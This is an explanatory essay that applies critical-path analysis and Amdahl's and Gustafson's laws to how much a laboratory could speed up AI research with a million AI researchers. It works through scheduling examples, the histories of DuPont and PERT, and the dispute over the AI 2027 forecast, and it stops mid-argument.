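# Critical-path and Amdahl's-law analysis of research programs

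## How fast research could go with unlimited researchers

In a research program, some tasks cannot begin until others have ended. Critical-path analysis, a method from project planning, identifies the longest sequence of tasks that must follow one another, which sets the shortest time the program can take. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, relates the gain from speeding up one part of a job to the share of the job that stays as slow as before. Both apply to a question about AI research that once had no practical importance. Suppose a laboratory with a few thousand staff gains a million competent AI researchers overnight. It is working toward a particular result, such as a language model that answers as well as its present one and costs half as much to run. How much sooner does it get there, and what does it still have to wait for?

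A million researchers is a plausible number. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems could do AI research at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. "Overnight" is only a slight exaggeration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a laboratory can add artificial researchers by adding computing power, whereas training more human ones takes years. The new AI researchers would also need little time to get up to speed, because they can start with the same learned parameters and working notes as existing ones, according to Trammell (2026) in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

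By the end of 2026, AI has taken over some of the coding and research work at the leading laboratories. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure for the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization. Outside measurement of the acceleration has also begun, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*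 (2026).

An agent-workday measures effort, though, and nobody knows how much sooner extra effort would produce results. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that the usual growth models of automated research omit any limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell considers this limit important, and hardly anyone has studied it. Chan and colleagues, who on the whole think a radical acceleration is possible, concede that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as long training runs would slow progress.

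### Tasks, dependencies and chains

Suppose a baker wants to make a better rye loaf. Mixing a trial dough is a task, which is a piece of work with a start, an end and a result. Baking the dough is another task, and it cannot start until the dough has been mixed. When one task needs the result of another before it can start, the relation between them is called a dependency. Rising, baking and tasting each depend on the step before, so together with mixing they form a chain.

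Whether other bakers can speed up the work depends on which steps must wait for others. Say each trial takes six hours from mixing to tasting, and the baker has four trials in mind. Working alone with one small oven, she bakes one loaf at a time and needs 24 hours. If the trials compare four kinds of flour, she can write all four recipes at the start. Three friends with their own ovens each take one recipe, she bakes the fourth, and all the trials finish in six hours. The speedup, which is the old duration divided by the new one, is four.

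But suppose each recipe depends on how the last loaf came out. The first is too dense, so the second gets more water; the second is too wet, so the third stays longer in the oven. Now the trials themselves form a chain. The friends have nothing to do until the first loaf is ready, and the work takes 24 hours with four bakers or with four thousand. (They could bake in advance every second loaf that she might conceivably ask for. How far that trick goes in real research is a large part of what is in dispute.)

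Speedup here means reaching a given result sooner, not producing more results. Four thousand bakers could turn out thousands of other loaves, perhaps very good ones, while the rye recipe still progressed slowly. Something similar is already happening at AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude made a batch of more than 800 software fixes in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The company describes the fixes as an example of work that would otherwise not have been done. A laboratory with a million new researchers would surely do a great deal of this additional work, and its research could become much broader, but it could still reach the result it most wanted only a little sooner.

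The baker spends perhaps half an hour of her six hours thinking about the last loaf and working out the next recipe. For most of the rest, the dough rises and bakes. A research project also divides into thinking time and experiment time. Thinking time is the time people or AI systems spend on reasoning, coding and analysis, and a faster mind shortens it. Experiment time is the time a run or test takes to finish before anyone can use its result. A baker who thought ten times as fast would save nearly all of the half hour, but the dough would take just as long to rise and bake. Writing code counts as thinking time because its pace depends on whoever writes it.

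Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make its robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times. But Trammell adds that with an accurate enough simulator of the production line, the engineers could run many of their tests in parallel. Better tools can therefore remove some dependencies, so an analysis that treats today's chain of dependencies as permanent will overstate how long the work must take.

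### How a machine learning project runs

Most research at a company that builds language models aims to make the next model better or cheaper. A project begins with an idea, perhaps that a model would learn arithmetic sooner if its training text came in a different order. A researcher, or now often an AI agent, writes code to reorder the text and a test to score the result. In a small first run, computer chips train a miniature model on the reordered text, gradually adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the text well. The researcher compares its score with that of a miniature model trained on the text in the usual order. Often the code has a bug, or addition improves but division does not, so the researcher changes the code and runs it again. If the gain holds up, larger runs test whether it persists in bigger models. The company combines the ideas that pass with many from other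 teams in the final training run of the model it plans to release. Chan and colleagues note that such a run can take three months or more.

The order is looser in practice than this outline suggests. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and found loops inside loops. Someone coding one experiment gets an unexpected result, guesses the cause, and has to design another experiment to check the guess before continuing the first. One interviewee expected about five iterations of debugging for a fairly complex training method. The interviewees said that choosing a direction was vital but quick, and that engineering and debugging took up most of their time. Those interviews date from before AI agents wrote most of the code, so the split of hours has probably shifted a lot since. But the looping remains, and in 2026 Anthropic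 still described day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports interviews with five researchers who had worked at leading AI companies. They discussed why teams run small experiments before large ones. Most of the effort in a small experiment tends to go into writing the code, and teams fix most bugs at that scale, where a failed run wastes little computing power. A laboratory could launch the large run first, but a bug there would waste far more. Small runs cannot fully replace large ones because some methods work only at scale. One interviewee gave the example of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for OpenAI's earlier and smaller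 GPT-1 and GPT-2.

The balance between thinking time and experiment time therefore seems to change over a project. Early on, a researcher writes code for hours or days to prepare a run that may be short. Near the end, the code is mostly settled and the main remaining work is a long computation.

Research can also be held up waiting for people. At Anthropic, a reviewer must approve new code before it is merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck since Claude began writing most of the code. Review time is spent thinking, so more or faster reviewers would relieve the bottleneck, and the company now uses an automated Claude reviewer alongside the human ones.

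### More copies or faster thinking

A laboratory can add research labor by adding copies, meaning more researchers, human or AI, who work at the same time, or by making the same number of researchers think faster. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine both together, with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and computing power for experiments growing as it had in recent years. Forethought counts this as a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor, which is correct as a count of hours of thought. But 900 copies at human speed would supply the same number of hours, as would one researcher thinking 900 times as fast, and there is no reason to expect the three arrangements to finish a project at the same time.

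Some bugs make a program produce wrong results without reporting an error. A researcher looking for one might check the code that reads in the data, find it sound, and learn something that points to another part. Nine hundred copies of the researcher can check 900 possible causes at once, and if the actual cause is among them, they find it in about the time of one check. But if the fault lies in how two parts interact, and nobody would think of it before understanding both, the copies may be hardly faster than one researcher. A single researcher who thinks 900 times as fast goes through the original sequence of checks in one nine-hundredth of the thinking time, whether or not anyone could have listed the possible causes in advance.

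Copies therefore shorten the parts of a project that a team can divide, such as coding twenty versions of an idea or monitoring a hundred small runs and reading their logs. Faster thinking shortens those parts too, along with the parts that can't be divided, such as working out what a surprising score means and designing the next experiment. Copies must also avoid duplicating each other's work, since, as Trammell observes, two copies of the same paper, describing the same algorithm, are worth no more than one. A million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

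The distinction between more researchers and faster ones hardly mattered with human staff, since a laboratory could hire more people but could not make them think 30 times faster. With AI researchers, a laboratory can use the same hardware to run more of them or to run them faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about companies whose researchers have different amounts of time to work, describes AI systems as good as the best human researchers. One such system could run at 50 times human speed on about ten H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or at human speed on a fifth of one chip. Ten chips could then run one very fast researcher or somewhat more than fifty at human speed, because slower running is more efficient. A company with the hardware for a million AI researchers at human speed could instead run far fewer, faster ones.

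Adding researchers or making them think faster doesn't directly shorten experiments. If researchers think at 50 times human speed, each could do nearly a year's worth of thinking during a week-long run. Most of Forethought's interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint in the scenario put to them. Researchers could still use the extra thinking to choose better experiments, lose fewer runs to subtle mistakes, and stop unpromising runs early. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help, with some expecting small gains and others very large ones.

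More hardware can shorten a training run, but only up to a point. By the arithmetic of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a run that takes five years on 50,000 H100s would take a tenth of a year on 2.5 million of them, provided that the computation can be spread over that many chips. Often some of it can't be, because training runs consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell points out. Extra chips don't speed up that part, though they allow more experiments to run in parallel. Speeding it up would take a technical advance, such as faster chips.

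## The longest chain of dependent tasks

A dependency graph can show what a laboratory would still have to wait for if it had a million researchers. It has an arrow from each task to every task that must wait for it. Suppose a team wants to test a new training method on small models and then on larger ones. Everyone on the team thinks at human speed. Each task occupies one worker from start to end, and adding a second worker would not shorten it.

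The team designs the method (task A, 4 days) and then codes it (B, 3 days). It also builds the evaluation, a set of tests for the larger models (C, 5 days), which depends on no other task. Once the code is ready, twenty small runs of one day each can start (D). The analysis of the small runs (E, 2 days) requires all twenty results. A medium run (F, 6 days) requires both that analysis and the evaluation. Another analysis follows (G, 1 day), and then a large run (H, 10 days). The total work is 51 days, the time one worker would need to do every task in turn.

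### Finding the critical path

With unlimited workers, each task can start as soon as all the tasks it depends on have ended. The forward pass applies this rule from the beginning of the graph to find each task's earliest start. Design ends on day 4, coding on day 7, the small runs on day 8 and their analysis on day 10. The evaluation is ready on day 5, but the medium run also needs the analysis, so it starts on day 10. It ends on day 16, the second analysis on day 17 and the large run on day 27.

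The backward pass starts from day 27 and finds the latest day each task can start without delaying the end. The large run must start by day 17, the second analysis by day 16 and the medium run by day 10. The evaluation must therefore be ready by day 10, so this 5-day task can start as late as day 5. A task's slack is its latest start minus its earliest start.

| Task | Days | Waits for | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
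|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: design | 4 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: code | 3 | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C: evaluation | 5 | nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D: twenty small runs | 1 each | B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| E: analysis | 2 | all of D | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| F: medium run | 6 | C and E | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| G: analysis | 1 | F | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| H: large run | 10 | G | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The tasks without slack form the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks with the longest total duration. Here it runs from A through B, D, E, F and G to H, with twenty versions, one through each small run. Its duration of 27 days is the span, which is the time the program needs with unlimited workers. The speedup over a single worker is 51/27, or 1.89. Twenty workers are enough to reach it, and a twenty-first would always be idle.

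This way of planning comes from the chemical industry. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, date its beginnings to December 1956, when the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand Univac started a joint project on scheduling. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described the result, the critical path method, including both passes. (They drew each task as an arrow and called its slack "total float".)

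Their first full test was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which they divided into 393 jobs. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. The computer calculated that the plant could be finished two months before the authorized date at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1 percent more in variable direct cost. Hurrying every job to save the same four months would have cost far more. These savings were only projected, since DuPont ran the construction on its usual schedule. But its Louisville works adopted the method for maintenance shutdowns, and Kelley and Walker report that the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly because of better analysis.

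The US Navy developed a similar system, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), for its Polaris missile. Weaver (2014), in *History of Scheduling*, puts PERT six to twelve months behind DuPont's method but credits the PERT team with the term "critical path". PERT was meant for research and development from the start, unlike DuPont's method. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959), in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, represent a program as a network of events that must happen in order. Technical staff estimate the time between events, and PERT converts these estimates into probabilities.

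### What a limited number of workers can do

DuPont's calculation assumed there would be enough workers. In one case the schedule required 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent.

In one day, p workers do at most p days' worth of work, so the program takes at least work/p days. Each task on the critical path can start only after the previous one ends, so the program also takes at least the span. Its duration is therefore at least max(work/p, span).

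There is also an upper limit, provided that no worker stays idle while a task is ready to start. The main step of the proof comes from *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966), a study of computers with several processors. This step begins with the task that ended last and goes back from its start to the most recent moment when some worker was idle. The task cannot have been ready then, or the idle worker would have taken it, so somebody was still working on another task that it had to wait for, directly or through others. Repeating this search from the start of each task found, until there is no earlier idle time, gives a chain of tasks. Whenever anyone was idle, somebody else was working on a task in this chain.

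A chain cannot last longer than the span, and at most p − 1 workers are idle while one is busy. Idle time therefore adds up to at most (p − 1)·span. The p workers are present for p times the duration, and they spend all of it either working or idle. So p times the duration is at most work + (p − 1)·span, and dividing by p gives the limit:

duration ≤ work/p + (1 − 1/p)·span

Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) gives a shorter proof of the same formula for tasks of equal length. Suppose a computation takes t steps with unlimited processors, and one of those steps consists of s operations. With p processors, that step takes s/p units of time, rounded up to a whole number, which is at most (s + p − 1)/p. Adding this up over all t steps gives the formula, with t as the span.

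In the example, two or more workers can finish design, coding and the evaluation by day 7. After that, adding people speeds up only the twenty small runs.

| Workers | Lower limit (days) | Actual duration | Upper limit | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 27 | 31 | 33 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 27 | 28 | 29.4 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 27 | 27 | 28.2 | 1.89 |

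The second worker saves 15 days, and the next eighteen together save 9.

The best possible duration is at least work/p and at least the span. Any schedule that keeps workers busy whenever it can takes less than the sum of the two, so it takes at most twice as long as the best schedule, as Chen (2025) points out in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture at MIT. With a million workers, work/p is very small in a project of this size, so the lower and upper limits are both close to the span. Any such schedule then takes about as long as the best one, and it hardly matters who does which task first.

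The limits also show how much parallel work a program needs before a million workers could speed it up a millionfold. Chen calls the ratio of total work to span the parallelism of a computation, and advises programmers to aim for a parallelism ten times the number of processors. The example program has a parallelism of 1.89, while a million researchers would need a program with a parallelism of ten million by that rule.

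### Graham's anomaly

More workers can even make a schedule longer. Harvey Mudd College teaches this effect, known as Graham's anomaly, with an example of nine tasks. Whenever a worker is free, they take the lowest-numbered task that is ready. Task 1 takes 3 hours, and tasks 2, 3 and 4 take 2 hours each. Tasks 5 to 8 take 4 hours each and must wait for task 4. Task 9 takes 9 hours and must wait for task 1.

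With three workers, one starts the long task 9 at hour 3, as soon as task 1 is done. The other two share tasks 5 to 8, and the work ends at hour 12. A fourth worker can do task 4 at the start, which makes tasks 5 to 8 ready an hour before task 9. Those four tasks are also higher on the list, so the workers take them first. Nobody is free to start task 9 until hour 6, and the work ends at hour 15.

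Shortening tasks or removing dependencies can also make the whole job take longer. The three workers needed 12 hours before. They need 13 if every task takes an hour less, and 16 if the tasks keep their original lengths but tasks 5 and 6 no longer have to wait for task 4.

The fixed list causes the anomaly. Four workers who gave task 9 priority would finish in 12 hours, which is the span. Graham also proved a limit on the anomaly. When the number of workers changes from n to m and they keep to a list, the duration grows by a factor of at most 1 + (n − 1)/m, even if the list changes too. Going from three workers to four can therefore add at most half to the duration. For a laboratory that goes from 3,000 researchers to a million, the limit is 1.003, so it can ignore the anomaly. Shortening tasks can have a larger effect, because with the same n workers the factor can come close to 2 − 1/n.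 A laboratory whose tasks suddenly take less time should therefore review its priorities, although examples that bad have to be built on purpose.

### When another path takes over

Even with unlimited workers, shortening the critical path helps only until another path becomes equally long. Suppose the team finds that it can reuse old code and an old design. This cuts design from 4 days to 1, coding from 3 to 1, and the first analysis from 2 to 1. These savings total 6 days, but the project becomes only 5 days shorter because the medium run also needs the evaluation, which isn't ready until day 5. The critical path now consists of the evaluation, the medium run, the second analysis and the large run, and lasts 22 days, so further savings on design or coding wouldn't shorten the project.

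When Kelley and Walker presented their method in 1959, an engineer from Boeing asked them about this case. Walker replied that compressing a schedule adds critical paths and that the old one does not drop out entirely. That is true of their procedure, which shortens the cheapest critical tasks a little at a time. In the example, the procedure would stop shortening design and coding after saving 5 days, when both routes to the medium run would be critical. Saving another day before that run would mean shortening both routes, so each further day tends to cost more than the last.

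Today's critical path does not reliably show what will delay a project later, because a task with slack can become critical when other tasks get faster. In the original plan, the evaluation has slack and does not delay the project. If a laboratory automated design and coding but not the evaluation, it would soon be waiting for the evaluation.

### Uncertain durations

So far every task has had a known duration. Suppose instead that two tasks run in parallel, that each independently takes either 8 or 12 days with equal probability, and that the next task needs both. Each takes 10 days on average. Both are done on day 8 only if both are short, which has a probability of one in four. Otherwise the next task has to wait until day 12. The average wait is 8/4 + 3·12/4 = 11 days, so a plan that allows 10 days for each task is a day too short on average.

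In PERT, engineers gave an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each activity. The system used these to compute an expected duration and an estimate of the spread, but it ran the forward pass on the expected durations alone. Kelley and Walker objected that this makes all the computed dates too early, and that PERT should carry the whole probability distribution through the calculation.

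The error grows with the number of tasks that have to finish together. Suppose each of the twenty small runs in the A-to-H project has a 10 percent chance of failing, and a failed run has to be repeated the next day. The chance that all twenty succeed the first time is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so the analysis will usually start at least a day late. The team could avoid most of the delay by analyzing whichever runs had finished, but the graph doesn't show whether the research can do without the missing results.

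### Plans that change as the work proceeds

All these calculations need a task graph that someone can draw before the work begins. Engineers at DuPont's Louisville works at first doubted they could do this even for maintenance, since nobody knows what a reactor needs until someone opens it. But most of the jobs were the same at every shutdown, and most of the others were at least 90 percent likely. Kelley and Walker found that fewer than a dozen typical schedules were usually enough, because the slack in some tasks left room for unexpected work.

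Research is less regular. The PERT team's first report, the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task* (1958), lists three things that set research and development apart: the plan has to schedule intellectual as well as physical activity, there is little earlier experience to base estimates on, and the details of the program have to change frequently because nobody can predict specific results. The team's answer was to update the network continually, with the help of a computer.

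Polaris became famous as proof that this worked. The program involved about 3,000 contractors and agencies, and the missile was a success. *They wrote the book*, a history of scheduling from the Project Management Institute, reports that Vice Admiral Raborn, who directed the program, credited PERT with saving a year. He made that claim in 1959, before the missile had entered service.

Sapolsky, a political scientist, concluded that PERT contributed nothing directly to the program's technical success. The technical managers resisted the system until they realized that the admiral wanted only the appearance of using it. But Sapolsky also concluded, in a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), that the office won its battles for funds and priority because people believed in its management system, whether or not the parts of the system worked. *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*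 (Engwall, 2012) still treats Sapolsky's 1972 book as the classic study of the program.

Sapolsky's account is more credible than Raborn's, since Raborn had a program to defend. But it concerns PERT's use as a management tool and does not affect the arithmetic of dependencies. The missile's builders had to wait for one another's parts whether or not anyone kept an accurate chart. Still, the most famous use of critical-path analysis in research is no evidence that such charts predict how long research will take.

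One reason they may fail is that research includes some tasks that nobody ends up doing and others that people have to repeat. Neither PERT nor the critical path method can represent such tasks. *GERT* (Pritsker, 1966) proposed a more general network, the Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique, which grew out of a study of the countdown for NASA's Apollo spacecraft. After a test, the crew may carry on, look for a fault or run the test again. Each branch in a GERT network therefore has a probability as well as a duration, and a branch may lead back to an earlier point. A PERT network is the special case in which every branch is certain and each event occurs only after all the branches leading to it are complete.

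*Planning R & D Projects Using GERT* (Enlow and Pritsker, 1969) applies the technique to research. In one example, a maker of integrated circuits needs extremely pure silicon crystals. It can look for a substitute material, purify the crystals after growing them, or improve how it grows them. The company needs only one of these to succeed, but a PERT network would require it to complete all three.

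A loop also lengthens the A-to-H project. Suppose the medium run and its analysis have an even chance each time of showing that the method is good enough for the large run. If they don't, the team adjusts the method slightly and repeats both, which takes another 7 days. The team needs two attempts on average, so the average duration with unlimited workers rises from 27 days to 34. One project in eight takes 48 days or more. Average total work also rises by 7 days, to 58, and the ratio of average total work to average duration falls from 1.89 to 1.71.

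Enlow and Pritsker warn that a loop is appropriate only if each attempt starts from the same position as the one before, as with repeated throws of a die. A team that learns from its failures starts the second attempt in a better position, so the planner has to draw the attempts one after another, each with its own probability of success. If the chance of success rises to three in four after the first failure, the average duration is 31.7 days. These probabilities are hard to know in advance, and for new research they are mostly guesses.

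GERT also allows for alternatives that run at the same time, with work continuing as soon as one succeeds. Take again the two tasks that last 8 or 12 days with equal probability. If the next task needs only one of them, it can start after 9 days on average, instead of the 11 days when it needs both. Extra workers can use this to shorten a loop. Suppose the team prepares four versions of its method and tests them all at once in medium runs, each with an independent 50% chance of success. At least one will pass in 15 cases out of 16, and the average duration of the project falls from 34 days to about 27.5. The team must be able to write down all four versions before it sees how the first one fails.

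## The serial fraction and Amdahl's law

The serial fraction f is the share of a project's original time that a given kind of added help cannot shorten. Amdahl's law turns a guess at f into a limit on the speedup from that help. Someone may be able to guess f even when nobody can draw the project's dependency graph.

Suppose the help consists of more workers, and that a job takes one worker one unit of time. A fraction f of the job has to happen step by step, and the rest divides evenly among any number of workers. With n workers, the step-by-step part still takes f and the rest takes (1 − f)/n. The speedup is therefore

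S(n) = 1/(f + (1 − f)/n)

As n grows, (1 − f)/n shrinks toward zero, so the speedup approaches 1/f but never exceeds it.

| Serial fraction f | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.17 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |

If a tenth of a job is serial, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and adding another 990 less than doubles that speedup. For a serial fraction f, the speedup reaches half its limit of 1/f with n = (1 − f)/f workers, because the serial and parallel parts then take equally long. If f is 1 percent, that happens at 99 workers. For a million researchers to finish half a million times as fast as one, f would have to be about one in a million, or half a minute of serial work in each year of total work.

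Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the argument without equations in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data. This share had hardly changed in ten years, and the work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might cut it by a factor of two, but almost certainly not by three. Halving it leaves 20 of every 100 original instructions, so the limit on speedup is 100/20, or 5. A cut by a factor of three would raise the limit only to 7.5. Amdahl concluded that effort to increase parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

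Leiserson writes in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* that critics of parallel computing used this argument through the 1970s and 1980s, although many applications have since turned out to run well on parallel machines. The algebra was sound, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* reports that many practical programs have a much smaller serial fraction f than people had imagined. Guesses about the serial fraction of research could also be too high.

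### The serial fraction of a graph

With unlimited workers, a project's speedup is its total work divided by its span. Amdahl's limit is 1/f, so the two agree if f is the span divided by the work. For the A-to-H project, f is 27/51, or 53 percent. Leiserson, a computer scientist at MIT, treats Amdahl's law as a special case of the limit set by the span, and gives an example with 18 instructions of equal length. The longest chain has nine, so adding processors can at most double the speed, although Leiserson says the graph looks more parallel than that.

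Counting only the steps that must run alone as serial can overstate the possible speedup. Leiserson's graph has four such steps, and *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) shows that counting only those gives a limit of 18/4, or 4.5, more than twice what is possible. In the A-to-H project, only the medium run, the second analysis and the large run must happen alone. They take 17 of the 51 days, which suggests a limit of 3, but the real limit is 1.89. Design, coding and the first analysis can overlap with building the evaluation, but that doesn't mean they can be divided among any number of workers. Estimating f by asking researchers which of their tasks could overlap with something else will therefore probably give too low a figure.

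Even the correct f predicts only the limit that speedup approaches as workers are added. For two workers on the A-to-H project, Amdahl's formula with f at 53 percent gives a speedup of 1.31, but the actual speedup was 1.42. When f equals span divided by work, the formula gives a duration of span + (work − span)/n, which is the upper limit Graham proved for any schedule without needless idling. Amdahl's formula therefore gives the speedup that such a schedule guarantees, and a good schedule may do better.

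How much better depends on the shape of the graph. Suppose another project consists of a 27-day chain and one separate 24-day task. It has the same work, span and f as the A-to-H project, but it reaches the full speedup of 1.89 with two workers, while the A-to-H project needs twenty.

The serial fraction f also does not show which task to shorten. If the team halved the time for building the evaluation, total work would fall to 48.5 days and f would rise to 56 percent, but the project would still take 27 days with unlimited workers.

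### More workers or faster activities

People also use Amdahl's formula when some activities get faster and others don't. Course notes from Indiana University describe a computation that runs partly at one speed and partly at another, so its overall speed depends on how much of it runs at each. Similarly, AI might make some research activities k times as fast and leave others unchanged. If f is the share of the original time spent on the unchanged activities, the speedup is 1/(f + (1 − f)/k). This is the same formula with k in place of n, but f is no longer the serial fraction.

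With twenty workers, the A-to-H project takes 27 days. Adding more copies doesn't shorten it, so the serial fraction f is 100 percent for added copies. Faster thinking shortens design, coding and both analyses, which take 10 of the 27 days, but not the runs, which take the other 17. For faster thinking, f is therefore 17/27, or 63 percent, and the maximum speedup is 1.59 times.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents. Liang models a task as many small decisions. The agents can make the routine ones, but a human has to make the novel ones, where the agents can't predict what the human wants. Liang uses the fraction of novel decisions as Amdahl's f. The human also checks the output and corrects errors. All this human work grows in proportion to the size of the task, so better agents reduce the effort per decision, but a task twice as large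 still needs twice the effort. Liang calls this result "essentially bookkeeping" because it follows from the assumptions.

Liang then supposes that about 90 percent of scientific labor is routine and 10 percent is a sequence of insights. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to tenfold, which Liang says matches the forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. The limit matches only the slow end of that range, because a century of progress would still take at least ten years. Five years would require a serial share of 5 percent or less. No measurement supports the 90 and 10 percent figures.

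A larger problem with the analogy is that people can divide up the work it treats as serial. A decision that needs a human need not wait for any other decision. Liang's model treats decisions as roughly independent, so several people could make them at the same time, as they do in the part of the paper about teams. There, adding people shortens the time until the coordination overhead outweighs the gain. With the overhead Liang chose, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten, and the shortest possible time falls from 100 units to 55.

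The claim that insights form a chain, each depending on the results of the last, is therefore a separate premise, though it may well be true of many discoveries. Adding more copies of an AI would not speed up such a chain, but faster thinking would. Liang points out that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a human could get through a year of such insights in a few days. The 10 percent would then be a serial fraction for copies and for agents that depend on human judgment, but mostly not for AI researchers who have the insights themselves. Liang also expects the model to fail if agents learn to do the novel part while working on a task, and thinks this is the most likely way for it to be proved wrong.

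### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988) reported in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories achieved speedups of 1,021 in simulating the stress in a beam, 1,020 for waves on a surface, and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. The serial parts of these programs took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time. With 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of about 200 if the serial part is 0.4 percent and about 110 if it is 0.8 percent.

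The explanation is that the simulations had grown with the machine. Users with a thousand processors seldom run their old problem in a thousandth of the time, Gustafson argued. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and the run takes about as long as before. Serial parts such as loading the program hardly grow at all. Suppose a run on N processors takes one unit of time, of which a share s′ is serial. A single processor would need s′ for the serial part and N times 1 − s′ for the rest, so

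scaled speedup = s′ + N(1 − s′)

If s′ is 10 percent and N is 1,000, the scaled speedup is about 900, while Amdahl's formula gives 9.9 for the same two numbers. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that the results differ because the percentages have different bases. Gustafson's s′ is the serial share of the running time on many processors, whereas Amdahl's f is the serial share on one. A single processor would spend 0.1 of its 900.1 units of time on the serial part, so f is about 0.011 percent, and with this f Amdahl's formula also gives 900. The two laws therefore agree about any given job, and Gustafson added that f falls as the job grows.

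Research resembles Gustafson's case when a laboratory wants as many results as possible within a year, because it then benefits from taking on a larger workload. The 800 software fixes that Claude made at Anthropic are an example. Liang likewise expects agents to take on more routine problems in the same time, rather than explore new ground faster. But when a laboratory is waiting for one particular result, its goal is fixed, and Amdahl's version is the right starting point.

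The A-to-H project shows the difference between them. If the team had 2,000 workers and made 2,000 small runs instead of 20, total work would rise to 2,031 days. The speedup by Gustafson's measure would rise from 1.89 to 75, but the large run would still end on day 27.

The extra runs might still help with the fixed goal. With 2,000 runs to compare, the team may find a better method, which is more likely to pass the medium run on the first attempt. Preparing four versions at once had a similar effect on the project with a loop. Extra parallel work can therefore shorten a chain when it saves a later repetition. Such gains diminish as researchers are added. In growth models, a parallelization exponent λ sets how fast they diminish, with n times as many researchers counting as n^λ times the effort.

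### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a 2025 forecast of AI development by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. They estimated how long human researchers would need, without help from AI or additional computing power, to get from an AI that matches the best engineers at coding to one that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. Their median estimates for the stages add up to well over a century. They then estimated that AI would speed up the research by a factor of 5 with a superhuman coder, 25 with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 with a "superintelligent" AI researcher and 2,000 at the end. These speedups reduce the total to a few years.

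The software engineer Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that factors of this size are possible only if AI speeds up almost every detail of the work. In the discussion below the post, Newman gave the argument in numbers:

1. AI research and development consists of many different activities, say 200, and each makes up at least 0.1 percent of the work.
2. At some point AI will be vastly better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but will give little or no help with the other 10.
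3. Those 10 activities make up at least 1 percent of the work, and the laboratory still has to do them.
4. Progress can therefore be at most 100 times as fast.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The real limit would be somewhat lower, because the 40 activities also take time. If they make up 4 percent of the work and AI does them ten times as fast, the limit is 1/(0.01 + 0.004), or about 71. That would rule out the factors of 250 and 2,000, but not those of 5 and 25.

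Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, rejected the premise that AI would not help with ten activities. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the job of the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Such a system is at least as good as humans at any activity that would otherwise hold up the work. If it works 30 times as fast as a human, it does the ten activities in a thirtieth of the time, even if it is no better at them and extra copies don't help. The limit on the overall speedup then rises from 100 to 3,000.

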